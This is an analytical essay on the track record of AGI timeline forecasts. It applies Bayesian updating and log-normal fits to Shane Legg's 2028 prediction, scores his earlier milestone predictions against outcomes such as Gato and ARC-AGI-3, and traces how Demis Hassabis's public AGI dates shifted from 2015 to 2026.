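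Some outsiders had already given AI models a numerical AGI score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult, which is close to the sample that Burnell and colleagues later chose, and divides cognition into ten areas. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with a critical weakness in long-term memory. A percentage is convenient for tracking progress, but Legg's test is pass or fail. A system that scored 95 percent would still fail if the missing 5 percent included something that people can typically do.

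In September 2026, Legg publicly rejected the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. According to 凤凰网, he called the pace of progress "very, very fast" and agreed that such models could do some impressive things, but doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. In 凤凰网's account, he named no typical human task at which Astra failed, the kind of evidence his own test requires. That same week, the DeepMind Institute's website introduced its opening essay, which Legg co-wrote, with the words "As we near AGI", but he did not change his forecast.

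### Whether the bar moved

Legg may not have had "minimal AGI" in mind in 2009, when he forecast "roughly" human-level AGI. If he meant the whole range of human ability, his comparable forecast today is the one for full AGI. The years from 2031 to 2034 still fall inside his 2009 range of 2018 to 2036, but the middle of his forecast would have moved several years later.

He also expects milder consequences than he once did. In 2023 he told Patel that human-level machine intelligence would be "economically transformative". Two years later he told Fry that reaching minimal AGI "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world", since the typical person isn't a Mozart or an Einstein. In the Halloween talk of 2009 he had imagined an algorithm going from nearly human level to superintelligence quite suddenly. By 2025 he expected AI to take years just to get from typical human ability to the best human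 ability.

There is a case that Legg only made his bar for AGI explicit and didn't lower it. He gave Patel his definition in 2023, when models were far weaker, and hasn't loosened it since. In one respect it is stricter than what he said in 2011, when he expected a human-level machine to be subhuman at some things. Now one such weakness disqualifies a system if people can typically do the task. His account to Fry also suggests that he had no precise bar to lower. He said he had proposed "AGI" as the name of a field of study, which needed no threshold. It needed one once people asked when AGI would arrive, and he conceded that perhaps he should have defined it then.

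His response to Astra supports the same conclusion. If he had wanted an easy success, he could have agreed that AGI had arrived, more than a year before 2028. This is only moderate evidence, because Astra belongs to a competitor, so Legg had a commercial reason to be unimpressed.

On balance, the second case is stronger. Legg's 2009 posts describe a machine that perceives, learns and plans roughly as a brain does. They neither require it to be a genius nor rule that out, so nobody can show that the two phrases refer to exactly the same event. But readers who take "AGI by 2028" to mean a machine that can match the greatest scientists are applying Legg's date to the wrong level of AGI. He has given only a rough range for that machine, in the early 2030s, without odds.

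## What it takes for a forecast to stay the same as time passes

In 2011, Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and he was still giving them in September 2026. If nothing happens, the probability of an event by a fixed date should fall as the date gets closer. To justify keeping the same figure, a forecaster therefore needs enough new evidence that the event is likely to offset the time that has passed.

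Pruss (2023) retells an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable engineer will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and the customer thinks morning and afternoon are equally likely. Suppose she also thinks every hour is equally likely. If he hasn't come by 10 a.m., two morning hours and four afternoon hours remain, so the chance of a morning visit has dropped from one in two to one in three. She has learned something just by waiting. To keep saying "50 percent by noon", she would need another reason, such as a message that he has just left his previous job.

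### Two curves from one forecaster

How far Legg's figure should have fallen depends on how he spread his probability over the years. He described the spread as log-normal. Such a curve has two parameters, μ, which sets its middle, and σ, which sets its width. Counting in years from the date on which the curve starts:

mode = e^(μ − σ²)  median = e^μ  mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

If the curve starts on 1 January 2010, just after Legg published his figures, and each year he named means 1 January of that year, his mode of 2025 is 15 years from the start and his mean of 2028 is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ and leaves 18/15 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.35. The median is then 16.9 years from the start, at the very end of 2026, or roughly 2027, a year before the mean.

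The fit doesn't use Legg's 90 percent region, so we can check the fit against it. The narrowest interval that holds 90 percent of this curve's probability runs from 2018 to 2037, and Legg gave 2018 to 2036 in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The close match is reassuring because he didn't call the distribution log-normal until a year later.

In the 2011 interview he gave a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. A curve that starts on 1 January 2011 therefore has a median of 17 years. It matches the 2018 figure with a σ of 0.69 and the 2050 figure with a σ of 0.65. With a σ of 0.67, it comes within about a year of both dates.

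| | Narrow curve (2009 figures) | Wide curve (2011 interview) |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Mode | 2025 | 2022 |
| Median | 2027 | 2028 |
| Mean | 2028 | 2032 |
| Middle 80 percent | 2021 to 2036 | 2018 to 2051 |
| Chance of arrival after the start of 2050 | 0.7% | 11% |

The medians are only a year apart, but the narrow curve leaves very little chance that AGI arrives later than 2050, while the wide curve leaves a real possibility. Legg stated both sets of figures in 2011, and no single log-normal curve fits both.

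### The chance that remains

In December 2025, by Legg's own account, even minimal AGI was still about two years away. Suppose he had kept the narrow curve since 2010 and learned nothing except that AGI hadn't come. He would have to cross out the years up to the end of 2025 and rescale the rest so that it added up to 100 percent. The curve had given a 62.9 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2028, of which 43.5 points fell before the end of 2025:

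(0.629 − 0.435) / (1 − 0.435) = 0.34

The same calculation on the wide curve gives (0.534 − 0.426) / (1 − 0.426) = 0.19. With no other change in belief, the probability would therefore have dropped to 34 percent on the narrow curve or 19 percent on the wide one, and the date by which the odds are even would have moved to late 2030 or late 2035, respectively.

Getting from there back to 50 percent takes evidence, and a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong it must be. The rule uses odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 than if it arrives later. A 34 percent chance is odds of about one to two, so reaching 50 percent, which is even odds, takes a factor of about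 2. A 19 percent chance is odds of about one to four, so it takes a factor of about 4.

| No AGI by | Chance by end of 2028, narrow curve | Factor needed for 50% | Chance by end of 2028, wide curve | Factor needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the curve | 63% | – | 53% | – |
| End of October 2023 | 48% | 1.1 | 30% | 2.4 |
| End of 2025 | 34% | 1.9 | 19% | 4.3 |
| End of September 2026 | 28% | 2.6 | 15% | 5.9 |

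The chances depend a little on how Legg's dates are read. If each year he named means the end of that year, the chances at the end of 2025 are 32 and 19 percent. If his current deadline is the start of 2028, they are 24 and 13 percent, so he needs stronger evidence to keep the same forecast. The table uses the later deadline.

On the narrow curve, Legg needed almost no evidence to support the forecast he gave Patel in October 2023. He had started at 63 percent for the end of 2028, and the passing years alone would have lowered that to about 50. Nearly all the evidence he needed had to come after that interview. On the wide curve, he already needed evidence worth a factor of more than 2 in 2023.

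These factors are modest. Two independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 2 each combine to give a factor of 4. In 2010 no program could hold a conversation on an arbitrary subject or write useful software, and by the end of 2025 language models did both. If such progress is twice as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it arrives later, it provides the factor that the narrow curve requires. A factor of 4 is easier to dispute, because the evidence also includes disappointments, such as the models' poor learning over long periods. Legg's figure could be reasonable, but he has never published this calculation, so readers can't see how he got back to it.

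### Why good forecasts don't drift predictably

A forecaster should change her forecast when evidence arrives, but she shouldn't be able to predict which way, on average, it will change. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, explain this with a weekly forecast of rain on Friday. If somebody says 80 percent every Monday and 20 percent every Tuesday, at least one set of forecasts must be wrong, because it can't rain on both 80 and 20 percent of the same Fridays. Somebody who says 50 percent every Monday, then 60 percent on half the Tuesdays and 40 percent on the other half, can be right on both days, because her Tuesday forecasts average out to her Monday forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

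Legg's curves are consistent with the rule, even though the chance of AGI by 2028 was bound to fall for as long as AGI failed to arrive, because in 2010 he couldn't know that it would fail to arrive. The narrow curve gave a 44 percent chance that AGI would exist by the end of 2025, which would have raised his forecast to 100 percent, and a 56 percent chance that it wouldn't, which would have lowered it to 34 percent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 63 percent, which is where he began. A rational forecast can be likely to fall a little, as long as a smaller chance of a large rise balances it.

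The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a related pattern in beliefs about the dangers of AI. When a new model such as GPT-4 improves on the last one, many people who hadn't been worried become much more worried. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but if they had expected it, they should have been more worried already.

This creates some difficulty for Legg. He told Patel that what had happened with language models was "very aligned" with his 2008 thesis, in which he had treated good prediction as most of what general intelligence requires. If he had been sure all along that such models would come by the 2020s, whether AGI was early or late, their arrival was no evidence about 2028 and can't have offset the years that passed. He was probably much less sure than that, so their arrival could still count as evidence. Similarly, a builder who has promised a house by June expects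 the roof to be on by April, but getting it on by then still makes June more likely, because houses that finish late often have late roofs too.

### How little a steady number proves

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that if a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement in her belief equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50 percent, and falls to zero when she is certain. If her belief starts at 50 percent and ends in certainty, the squared changes should therefore add up to 0.25 on average, whatever the subject.

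Someone who says "50 percent by 2028" every year until the question is settled changes her belief only once, from 0.5 to either 1 or 0. The square of that change is 0.25, which is exactly the amount of movement the test expects, even if she never read a paper. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test can never detect a mistake in a change that starts from 50 percent, which is the probability Legg gave.

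Other steady records are just as hard to fault. One of their examples is a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe during the campaign. If he starts with a 50 percent chance of avoiding one, an observer's confidence that he will win should rise slightly each day he does. If he wins, that confidence will have gone from 50 to 100 percent in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing, and every step will have been correct. So a single record with hardly any movement can't show that a forecaster is irrational. Their worst-case bounds don't set a minimum for total movement even across 20 separate questions that start at 50 percent. Across 200, the total should be at least 14.6, and the average would be 50. Legg's record on AGI covers only one question, which hasn't been resolved yet.

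Someone who ignores part of the evidence can also pass the test, because her beliefs look like those of a rational person who never received it. A forecast stated as an average year is even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any sequence of expected values, however steady or erratic, could be rational if nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. We can therefore tell little about whether Legg's unchanged mean of 2028 was rational without knowing how widely he spread his probabilities around it.

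Some evidence favours keeping a forecast steady. When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20 percent more than they should have. A forecaster who doesn't react to every headline may be avoiding a common mistake. But those questions concerned events over a few years, and the result can't show whether a particular forecaster who hardly changed a forecast over fifteen years was patient or inattentive.

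Forecasters who explain each revision are easier to judge, because readers can assess each reason separately. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explains its revisions every few months. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The term means AI good enough at coding that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo now thought the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every four months, instead of the five and a half he had assumed earlier. Another was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of how capable an automated coder had to be.

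The group made its next big revision after METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They brought their forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027 and began looking for the fault in the model. A large revision is the right response to a surprise, but a group that was often surprised by this much would have a poor model. Legg's forecast is only a number, so it can't be tested in this way.

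### What the curves leave out

These calculations assume that Legg was forecasting the same thing throughout. If his original target was closer to full AGI, the right comparison is with his current range for full AGI, 2031 to 2034, which he gave without odds. If he had adjusted his original forecast only for the passage of time, its 50% date at the end of 2025 would have been late 2030 or late 2035, and his range falls between the two. In that case, the passage of time and a less demanding target for the 2028 date might explain his current forecasts without any encouraging evidence.

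Legg could also have had a differently shaped curve in mind, whatever he called it. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed a Pareto distribution for when researchers would have a clear path to AGI. Under that distribution, the longer people have waited, the longer they should expect to keep waiting. If the chance of arrival were instead the same every year, the expected wait would never change, and a forecaster could honestly say "ten years from now" for decades.

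But no choice of shape removes the problem completely. In the interview, Legg gave a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2018 and a 50 percent chance by 2028. Once 2018 had passed without AGI, his forecast implied a 44 percent chance by 2028 (40 of the remaining 90 points). By the end of 2025, still without AGI, that chance would have fallen further, because he had put some of those 40 points on the years in between, including 2025, which he had called the most likely year.

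## Legg's smaller predictions and what happened to them

Nobody can score Legg's forecast for 2028 yet, but between October 2009 and December 2011 he made several smaller predictions whose deadlines have passed. Most were steps in his argument for 2028, so their failure would be a reason to trust that date less.

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers at "about 10^18 FLOPS" | December 2009 | 2020 | 0.44 × 10^18 in 2020, 1.1 × 10^18 in May 2022 |
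| Petaflop desktops "widely available" | October 2009 | Early 2020s | Missed in 32-bit arithmetic, met in 8-bit |
| Reinforcement learning in the brain "fairly well understood" | October 2009 | Before 2020, or the early 2020s at the latest | Partly right |
| Learned models that "essentially fill the role of cortex" | December 2009 | End of 2019 | The right kind of model existed, but it was too limited |
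| "An impressive proto-AGI" | December 2011 | End of 2019 | Nearest match in May 2022, without hearing |

### Computing power

FLOPS are floating-point operations per second, or roughly calculations with decimal numbers. The graph in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* showed scores on LINPACK, which requires 64-bit arithmetic, accurate to about 16 digits. On that measure, the fastest machine of November 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 0.44 × 10^18 FLOPS. In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the official ranking to pass 10^18. Legg's prediction was off by a factor of a little over two, or about a year and a half. This is a small error for a prediction that supercomputers would become almost 600 times faster in eleven years.

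Fugaku did pass 10^18 in 2020 on a companion test that allows less precise arithmetic. Neural networks need little precision, so this may be the better measure for AI, but it isn't the one Legg plotted.

His next prediction, 10^20 FLOPS before 2030, also depends on the choice of measure. The LINPACK record in November 2025 was 1.8 × 10^18, so it would have to rise more than 50-fold in about four years. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a theoretical peak of about 10^20, and the AI company xAI installed that many at one site in 2024.

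Wood recorded the desktop prediction without specifying how to measure speed. That December, Legg himself judged PCs by how fast they could multiply large tables of 32-bit numbers. In that 32-bit arithmetic, two of Nvidia's best gaming cards from late 2022 have a combined theoretical peak of about 0.17 petaflops. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is often enough for running a neural network, the same pair peaks at about 1.3 petaflops. Anyone could buy the pair for roughly $3,200.

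Legg made a bolder claim about these cards in *The Teenies*, a blog post from around New Year 2010 with his predictions for the coming decade. He expected the graphics-card market to collapse because the cards would become more powerful than consumers needed. After readers objected, he softened the claim on 15 January, estimating that 3D displays, higher resolution and better graphics might together need about 100 times more computation, enough to sustain demand through the decade. The market never collapsed, and AI later became its largest source of demand. Legg already knew that the cards sped up the training of neural networks, but he left this use out of his estimate.

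### The brain and a substitute for the cortex

The prediction about reinforcement learning in the brain came mostly from the neuroscientists Legg had asked, and it has no clear test. Experiments in the 2010s supported their central idea. When experimenters switched on dopamine cells, which signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected, animals learned much as temporal difference learning predicts. In January 2020, researchers from DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine cells in mice respond as if each used a different forecast, some high and some low, so that together they represent a range of possible rewards.

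But in 2022 a team led from the University of California, San Francisco, reported experiments on mice that it thought contradicted temporal difference learning. The results fitted a theory that animals look back from a reward to find its cause. Researchers also had not settled which version of temporal difference learning the brain uses, though Legg had expected them to by about 2011. They knew much more than in 2009 but still disagreed about the basic algorithm.

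Legg's guess about the cortex was more important to his argument. By the end of 2019 there was no AGI in which a model could "fill the role of cortex", so the prediction failed if read literally. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, was arguably the kind of model he meant, since it had many layers, learned from examples and generated sequences. But it handled only text, whereas the cortex also deals with sight, hearing and movement. Even in December 2025 Legg thought the best models reasoned poorly about images.

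None of the four lines of research Legg had named produced GPT-2, which used the transformer, a network design from 2017. He had ended his list with "etc.", so he wasn't relying on those four alone. In *The Teenies* he also correctly predicted that scientists would still not understand the cortex very well by 2020. Engineers made much faster progress than neuroscientists, as his argument required.

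### Gato and the proto-AGI

On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. No such system existed at the end of 2019.

The nearest match came from his own company in May 2022. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) described Gato, a single transformer that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato converts its inputs and outputs into tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of words, patches of an image, button presses or the positions of a robot's joints. It predicts the next token, as a language model does. In a game, that token is a button press. After the press is carried out, the game's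 new image is added to the sequence and Gato predicts again.

Gato trained on 604 tasks. In 596 of them it controlled something, such as a game character, a simulated body or a robot arm. The other eight were collections of text and images. It learned by imitation. For most of the control tasks, it copied recordings of the better attempts by a specialist program that had already learned the task by trial and error.

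Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale from 0, for random actions, to 100, for the specialist. Gato scored over 50 on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, and it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a program built only for stacking. Reed and colleagues described its conversational replies as often superficial or factually incorrect.

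Gato therefore learned basic vision, movement and language in a single network, about two and a half years after Legg's deadline, but it couldn't hear because none of its training data was audio.

Gato's record on new problems was mixed. When Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of a smaller version's training, it needed further training on demonstrations of each. Earlier training on other tasks helped with some of the four, but on the Atari game Boxing a network with no earlier training did better. The best result came from the robot arm. Gato's earlier stacking data covered only red blocks on blue ones, but after training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green it succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for a program trained on those demonstrations alone.

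In Legg's defence, developers could probably have built something like Gato by 2019 if anyone had tried hard. The main components existed by then. The transformer was two years old, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters to Gato's 1.2 billion. Gato trained for about four days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips, a type Google had announced in 2018. Reed and colleagues mention a 2017 network that trained on eight speech, image and text tasks, so one system had already combined sound, vision and language, though not movement.

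This defence is convincing about what was technically possible, but Legg had predicted that he would *see* a proto-AGI. A forecaster also has to predict what researchers will choose to build, and Legg worked at one of the companies best placed to build one. The defence helps him more on the 2028 question, because it suggests that priorities caused the delay, rather than a technical obstacle that might also delay AGI.

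### The games milestone

In the 2011 interview, Legg was asked what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He called the question difficult and said, without giving a date, that "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn to play "a really wide range of games" from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them.

Gato played many games from their pictures, but its failure on Boxing is evidence against transfer. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a later Google DeepMind agent that comes closer. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. It trained on seven commercial games and three research environments, where it nearly matched experienced human players on short tasks.

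The team then tried it on games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor completed tasks in two. Beginners succeeded on about 19 percent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks at their first attempt, so the tasks were not easy, but the team warns against comparing the figures too directly. The beginners learned the game within two or three tasks.

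Ordinary Gemini models, without training on gameplay, succeeded on only 3 to 7 percent of tasks in the ten training environments, so practice in games was essential. But some of SIMA 2's ability in Minecraft probably came from text and pictures about the game in Gemini's training data, and the results don't separate this from what it learned from other games. The team also tested SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, partly because Gemini's training data was less likely to cover it. SIMA 2 did better than its predecessor there too, and it improved further by practising tasks that another Gemini model set and scored.

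SIMA 2's tasks were mostly short ones, like finding a campfire or collecting wood. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports a much longer task. Four agents running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon started in a new world and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The agents divided up the work themselves, and one located the dragon's hidden portal by throwing two magical objects from different places and calculating where their paths crossed.

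However, the agents received text instead of images. The text listed the blocks and creatures around them, including blocks behind solid rock, and the agents acted by writing code. Faldor and colleagues write that playing from pixels "remains much harder". They also note that the model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, so the run did not test whether it could learn an unfamiliar game.

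ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, does test that. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal moves, but no rules or stated goal. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more moves than a baseline set by first-time human players. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. By September it was 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent by December with a special test setup.

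The setup makes a large difference to the score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the gain came from letting an earlier model keep its past reasoning and condense its history when it grew too long. The result is still real, since these settings change the model's memory, but they make it harder to tell how much of the rise since March came from better models.

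A coloured grid is also much simpler to perceive than a 3D world on a screen. SIMA 2 has the perception that Legg asked for, the Argon team has the endurance, and Astra can work out unfamiliar games, but no result combines all three. Legg's milestone looks close and, on a generous reading, may already have been met. If SIMA 2 met it in December 2025, his five years would end in December 2030.

### What the record is worth for 2028

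Many of Legg's correct predictions are weak evidence of his judgement on AGI. He admitted in *The Teenies* that he felt he was "just predicting the obvious". Somebody who expected AGI in 2100 could also have predicted faster computers and more machine learning, so being right about those isn't evidence for 2028 over 2100.

A more informative prediction was that more groups would start AGI projects, "particularly from 2015 onwards", and that they would become well funded. One reader thought it sounded more like a wish. OpenAI began in December 2015, and large investments followed. But Legg helped bring this about. In his reply he mentioned that he and a few colleagues were looking for funding, and he co-founded DeepMind before the end of 2010.

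Research on AI predictions in general also gives reason for caution. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier ones that had failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Legg's 2009 figures, 2025 and 2028, fall in that range, at 16 and 19 years away.

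Legg's misses suggest that his predicted dates tend to be somewhat early. The exaflop supercomputer took about 13 percent longer than he predicted, and Gato, if it counts, took about 30 percent longer. When he restated his forecast in December 2011, the end of 2028 was 17 years away. Extending those 17 years by the same percentages gives a date between early 2031 and the start of 2034.

Two cases are far too few to justify correcting his forecast this way, and the larger delay may not apply to AGI at all. Legg expected one system to acquire basic sight, hearing, movement and language first, and then to improve. Instead, language improved much faster than the others. By 2022, when Gato was stacking blocks, other models were already much better at conversation, and they had been built without a proto-AGI coming first.

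## Demis Hassabis's public dates, 2010 to 2026

Hassabis has made most of his forecasts in conversation, as a number of years from the day he was speaking. The last column below shows the calendar years, counted from that day. In 2015 he spoke of "human-level, general" AI. Since 2025 he has used AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, which is closer to Legg's full AGI than to Legg's minimal AGI.

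| When | Setting | What he said | Odds | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | British Museum lecture | "many decades away" | – | 2045 or later |
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | – | 2026 to 2033 |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's podcast | Wouldn't be surprised if it came in the next decade | – | By 2034 |
| January 2025 | Interview | "three to five years away" | "probably" | 2028 to 2030 |
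| 2025 | Panel in Paris | By the end of the decade (moderator's summary) | 50% | By 2030 |
| June 2025 | Video interview | "in the next five to 10 years" | "maybe 50%" | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos panel | "still on the same kind of timeline" | 50% implied | By 2030 |
| January 2026 | Davos podcast recording | "five to 10 years away" | – | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | Podcast interview | "within the next 5 years" | "a very good chance" | By 2031 |
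| May 2026 | Stanford talk | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | – | 2029 to 2031 |
| May 2026 | Press interview | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | – | 2029 or 2030 |
| July 2026 | Essay | "only a few short years away" | "probably" | No clear date |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal profile | Two to three years | – | 2028 to 2029 |

The first row assumes that "many decades" means at least three decades, and the second assumes that "a few years" means about three years. On these readings, Hassabis's expected date moved much earlier between 2015 and 2023, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

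### From decades to years

Hassabis gave the longest of these forecasts on 4 November 2015, in a public lecture for the Royal Television Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology. According to *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015), he told an audience that included many television people that human-level, general AI was many decades away, but that the debate about its ethics should start now. Asked about Stephen Hawking's warnings, he said that the science-fiction scenarios were also many decades away. In the same session he gave a much nearer date for better systems for recommending programmes, which he predicted would be available in four or five years.

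By 2 May 2023, the month after Google put him in charge of its merged AI laboratory, Hassabis had told a conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reports that he based this on recent progress, which he called "pretty incredible". He saw no reason for it to slow down and thought it might even accelerate. This reasoning doesn't explain why he had stopped expecting AGI to take many decades.

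He came closer to an explanation three years later, in a talk at Stanford University whose transcript McDowell (2026) published. Hassabis said the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years had probably been how effective transformers were for language. A system could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. If he had once thought that AI would need such experience first, learning that it didn't would be a good reason to bring his date forward. But he was explaining how chatbots had started a commercial race, and he didn't connect the remark with his forecast.

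The 2023 forecast is hard to prove wrong because it covers such a long period. "A few years" from May 2023 have more or less passed, but "within a decade" lasts until 2033, and Hassabis said only that AGI *could* be that close. He was similarly vague in 2024, when he said on Google DeepMind's podcast that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI came in the next decade.

### The same words, a later date

In January 2025 he was more definite, telling an interviewer that AGI was "probably three to five years away". He had just listed what the models lacked: reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to come up with their own scientific hypotheses. The short range is hard to reconcile with that list, because researchers were already publishing on hierarchical methods in the early 1990s and Hassabis didn't explain why the remaining problems should be solved by 2030. He was still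 more cautious than some of his competitors. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, reported that month that Hassabis didn't expect any laboratory to reach AGI that year, and that he criticised people who hyped it for business reasons.

Five months later, Hassabis gave a longer range. In WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), he told the journalist Steven Levy that the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years was "maybe 50%". He again pointed to missing abilities, especially consistency. The best systems could solve olympiad mathematics at gold-medal standard, yet they sometimes failed at school mathematics or at counting the letters in a word. He thought a general intelligence shouldn't have such large gaps.

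The near end of his range had moved from January 2028 to June 2030, and the far end from January 2030 to June 2035. The later starting point accounts for only five months of each shift. He gave Levy no reason for the rest and didn't mention the earlier, shorter range.

Hassabis may have held the same view throughout and summarised it in two ways. If he thought 2029 was the most likely year but also allowed for a long tail of later years, he could have said "three to five years" when thinking of the mode and "five to ten" when thinking of the median. In April 2026 he said that he had "a probability distribution around the timings", but he gave no figures from it, so nobody can check whether his answers came from a single distribution.

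His 50 percent figure is also ambiguous. He may have meant even odds that AGI would exist by 2035, or that the odds would become even at some point between 2030 and 2035. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, recalled that in Paris in 2025 he had given a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Her version puts even odds about five years sooner than the first reading does.

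Repeating a range like "five to ten years" also changes the dates it refers to. In May 2023 it would have meant 2028 to 2033. When Hassabis used it in June 2025 it meant 2030 to 2035, and by January 2026, when he used it again, it meant 2031 to 2036. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese account of his forecasts, describes him as holding to five to ten years for a long time, as steady as Mount Tai, but keeping the same range meant that the predicted dates kept moving later.

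### Two answers at Davos

Hassabis gave two different answers at Davos in January 2026. On a World Economic Forum panel, Beddoes asked whether he stood by his earlier forecast of a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade. He said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", despite remarkable progress. Coding and mathematics were easier to automate, he said, partly because their output could be verified. In the natural sciences, testing a prediction might require an experiment, which takes longer. He also thought one or two ingredients might be missing, especially for coming up with new questions or theories. But he said progress might speed up if AI systems could improve themselves without human help.

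In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview recorded at the same meeting, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. Sam Altman of OpenAI wished everyone would agree that the field had already passed AGI, and Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether it had. Hassabis replied with a demanding definition that included inventing new theories and genres of art, as well as physical intelligence, such as the body control of elite athletes. Including physical intelligence may explain the later date, since Beddoes had asked only about cognitive capabilities and Hassabis said robotics was still "way off" human physical skill.

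Yet later in the interview he wondered aloud about AI's timelines, asking, "Is it two years or five years?" He may have meant AI's wider effects or other people's forecasts. Either way, it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between two ranges he gave in the same week of public appearances, because he was answering slightly different questions and speaking without notes.

### The shorter dates of 2026

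In April, Hassabis told Harry Stebbings, host of the investment podcast 20VC, that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. He now thought AGI would very probably have arrived by 2031, the year in which his January range had begun. That change is too large to attribute to loose phrasing. When Stebbings asked whether five years was sooner than he had once thought, and whether his view had changed over time, Hassabis answered, "Not really," according to the transcript by Versolexis.

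He also told Stebbings that in most areas AI was ahead of where he had expected it to be. Normally that would bring a forecast forward, but the date could stay the same if the remaining problems had turned out harder than he expected. He named learning after training has finished, better memory, planning over many years, and consistency as remaining problems, but didn't say that any of them had turned out harder.

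Hassabis may have become less sure that AGI requires a breakthrough. In the January interview he leaned towards thinking that it would need one or two big breakthroughs beyond scaling up existing methods. In April he put the chance that something was missing at about 50/50. If so, he should expect AGI sooner, because nobody can plan when a breakthrough will happen. But he was speaking without a script both times, and he never gave this as the reason for a shorter date.

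In May, during the week of Google's annual developer conference, he told the Stanford audience that AGI was only a few years away. His date was 2030, though it appears in the automated transcript as "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". Fast Company Middle East quotes him giving the same year and margin.

This time he gave reasons. He said that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had become useful in people's work that year, as had models' ability to use other software, and that several things he had expected to take longer had arrived together. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, an interview he gave the following week, he said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. Axios attributed this to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He also described a "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make the engineers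 who build AI much more productive, though the systems weren't yet improving on their own.

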